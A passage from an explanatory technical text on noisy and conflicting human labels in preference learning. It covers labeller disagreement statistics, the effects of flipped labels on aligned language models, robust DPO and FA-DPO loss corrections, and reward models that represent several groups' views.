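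Some patterns of error, however, did less harm than random errors. In the two-legged walking task with 30% of comparisons wrong, RIME scored 363 with random errors and 517 when errors were more likely for clips with similar movements. Confusing two nearly identical attempts changes the reward very little. The same effect appeared when a small vision-language model, which judges images, was used to train an agent to balance a pole. The model misjudged about 46% of pairs, mostly similar images, yet its agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with random errors at the same rate. Both scores vary with the task's difficulty, and in a harder football task, none of the vision-language models tested could train the agent successfully.

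If the designer knows who gave each label, the agent can also look for patterns in each person's errors. Hosseini and colleagues tested their signed trust values with four simulated teachers, one of whom always gave the opposite of the right answer. In the sweeping task, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never. RIME evaluates each comparison separately, so it can't use the fact that the same teacher is always wrong.

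### How often people disagree about language models

The Bradley–Terry model is also the standard way to train reward models for chatbots. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the figures below show roughly how often.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two sets of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair. Labellers preferred different answers in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in one set and 24% of the 12,000 in the other. These figures don't count disagreements where everyone had at most a slight preference. Experts also disagreed in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three of them compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science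 than for the arts and daily life.

Full agreement becomes rarer with more judges. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten people repeated some comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They made the same choice in 74% of cases where their preference had been strong, but only 59% where it had been slight. The sample was small (75 comparisons in all).

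These percentages measure disagreement, not error. If two people each make random errors on 17% of comparisons, they will disagree on about 28%, close to the figure for the research reports. Two people who never make errors but want different things could also disagree on 28%. The rubric paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. But if the disagreements all came from random errors, a perfect model would match a single expert's labels 83% of the time.

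### What label errors do to language models

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the harm from labeling errors. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, reversed a chosen share of them, and trained a small language model on the result. They then counted how often its answers beat those of the original model.

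Each increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was at most 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at a 45% error rate but did harm at 50%. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the original, did not generally help, but discarding low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error.

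The researchers tried three kinds of error, and all did similar harm when they were equally frequent. But the errors were either completely random or most common on close pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that a consistent bias would be equally harmless at low rates.

More recent work suggests that large amounts of data can make up for random errors. Aouad and colleagues relate gains to the number of comparisons with a formula that held even when a third of the labels were reversed. In their theory, though, noisy labels require more comparisons than clean ones before the formula applies.

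### Correcting the loss

A designer can keep suspect labels and change the loss to allow for errors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model, uses the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) as an answer's reward. Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, and π₀ is the original model's probability. Training on a comparison therefore raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

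*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss used in a version called robust DPO. If a fraction e of labels are reversed at random, the loss for a label is:

[(1 − e) × loss for the label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose e is 0.1 and the model gives the better answer a probability of 99%. A correct label has an ordinary loss of 0.01, and a reversed label has a loss of 4.6. The correction changes these to −0.56 and 5.18. Nine correct labels and one reversed label then average 0.01, the same as ten correct labels with the ordinary loss. Without the correction, the average would be 0.47, and the model could lower it by becoming less confident in the better answer.

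The correction is right only on average. It makes the loss vary more from label to label, so training needs more data, and at e = 0.5 the formula divides by zero. The designer also has to know the error rate e. The guide says most real error rates lie between 5% and 20%, but the disagreement figures show how hard the rate is to measure.

Robust DPO assumes the same error rate for every comparison, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate rate for each one. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts the chance that a label is reversed from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model rates them. People may, for example, make more mistakes with long or difficult answers. FA-DPO uses this estimate as e in the formula (1 − 2e)P + e and trains the language model so that the result predicts the recorded labels, including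 the reversed ones.

FA-DPO greatly reduces the influence of surprising labels. If the model gives a labelled choice a 1% chance of being right, ordinary DPO gives the comparison a weight of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. FA-DPO gives it a weight of 0.07 if the estimated error rate is 10%. If the estimated rate is above 50%, FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite answer.

The theory behind FA-DPO requires accurate estimates of these error rates, but the method has to learn them from the same labels it is meant to correct. In the example of the roughly handled cup, people chose the rough attempt 74% of the time. Those labels are consistent with an 80% error rate, but also with people really preferring speed.

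### When disagreement is not an error

A more basic objection is that the dissenting label may be correct for the person who gave it. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disputed comparisons and recorded why people might have disagreed, allowing more than one reason for each.

| Possible cause | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
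| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most disputes were therefore about style or how to read the request, rather than one person being wrong. In the first set, people also disagreed about whether and how a chatbot should refuse.

When a reward model pools everyone's labels, training on it can make a language model almost always give the kind of answer that a modest majority prefers. Suppose 70% of people prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry model then gives short answers a reward advantage of 0.85. If the language model starts by giving short and long answers equally often, training at a strength of β = 3, in the formula used earlier for sycophancy, makes 93% of its answers short. The 30% of people who prefer long answers then get them only 7% of the time.

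Filtering can remove the preferences of smaller groups entirely. If only 3% of labellers prefer long answers, an accurate reward model gives their choices a probability of 3%. With the later threshold in the RIME example, the filter would discard all of these choices along with the mistakes. Signed trust could even reverse the labels of anyone who consistently disagreed with the majority. Hosseini and colleagues warn about this, and say that negative trust is appropriate only when everyone shares the same goal.

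Some labels may express neither an error nor a value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people asked to choose sometimes have only a weak preference or none, and that researchers should find out which before deciding how to combine the answers. The low repeat rate for slight preferences fits this argument. Asking people again can help, because someone with a settled view should give the same answer, although someone with a settled misunderstanding will also repeat theirs.

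### Modelling more than one view

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both which answer people would prefer and how much they would disagree. The model gives each answer an average reward and a variance. A high variance means that some people like the answer much more than others do, even if its average is similar to another answer's.

The test measured how often a model ranked a disputed pair as more disputed than an undisputed one. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored 44–49%, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. The new model scored 62% on one dataset and 58% on the other, and it predicted people's preferences as accurately as the ordinary models did. It detects disagreement only weakly, but it could flag some comparisons for a designer to handle separately. For example, if a request is unclear, the designer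 might want the chatbot to ask what the user meant.

Other methods learn different rewards for different people or groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites several, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Suppose a short answer is worth 1 to the 70% majority and nothing to the rest, while a medium-length answer is worth 0.8 to everyone. If people always choose the answer worth more to them, 70% of the labels favour the short answer, and so does a reward learned from the pooled labels. The medium answer is worth more on average, 0.8 compared with 0.7, but the comparisons don't record how much more one answer is worth to each person than the other. A method that maximises the value to the worst-served group picks the medium answer, because that group gets 0.8 from it and 0 from the short one.

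*PrefMoE* (2026) applies a related idea to robots, using crowdsourced comparisons. It trains several reward models and combines them with weights that depend on the behaviour being judged. This allows for conflicting patterns in the labels, but the method doesn't give each labeller a separate reward, because the weights don't depend on who gave the label.

*Hidden Consensus* points out that a method can take account of diverse views and still choose a single answer where several would have been acceptable. Training a separate reward model for each group avoids this, but each model then has fewer labels to learn from, so random errors do more damage. Separate models also don't show whether a group shares a value or a mistake. If a group of labellers believes a false claim, its reward model will favour answers that repeat the claim, and only checking the claim can reveal the problem.
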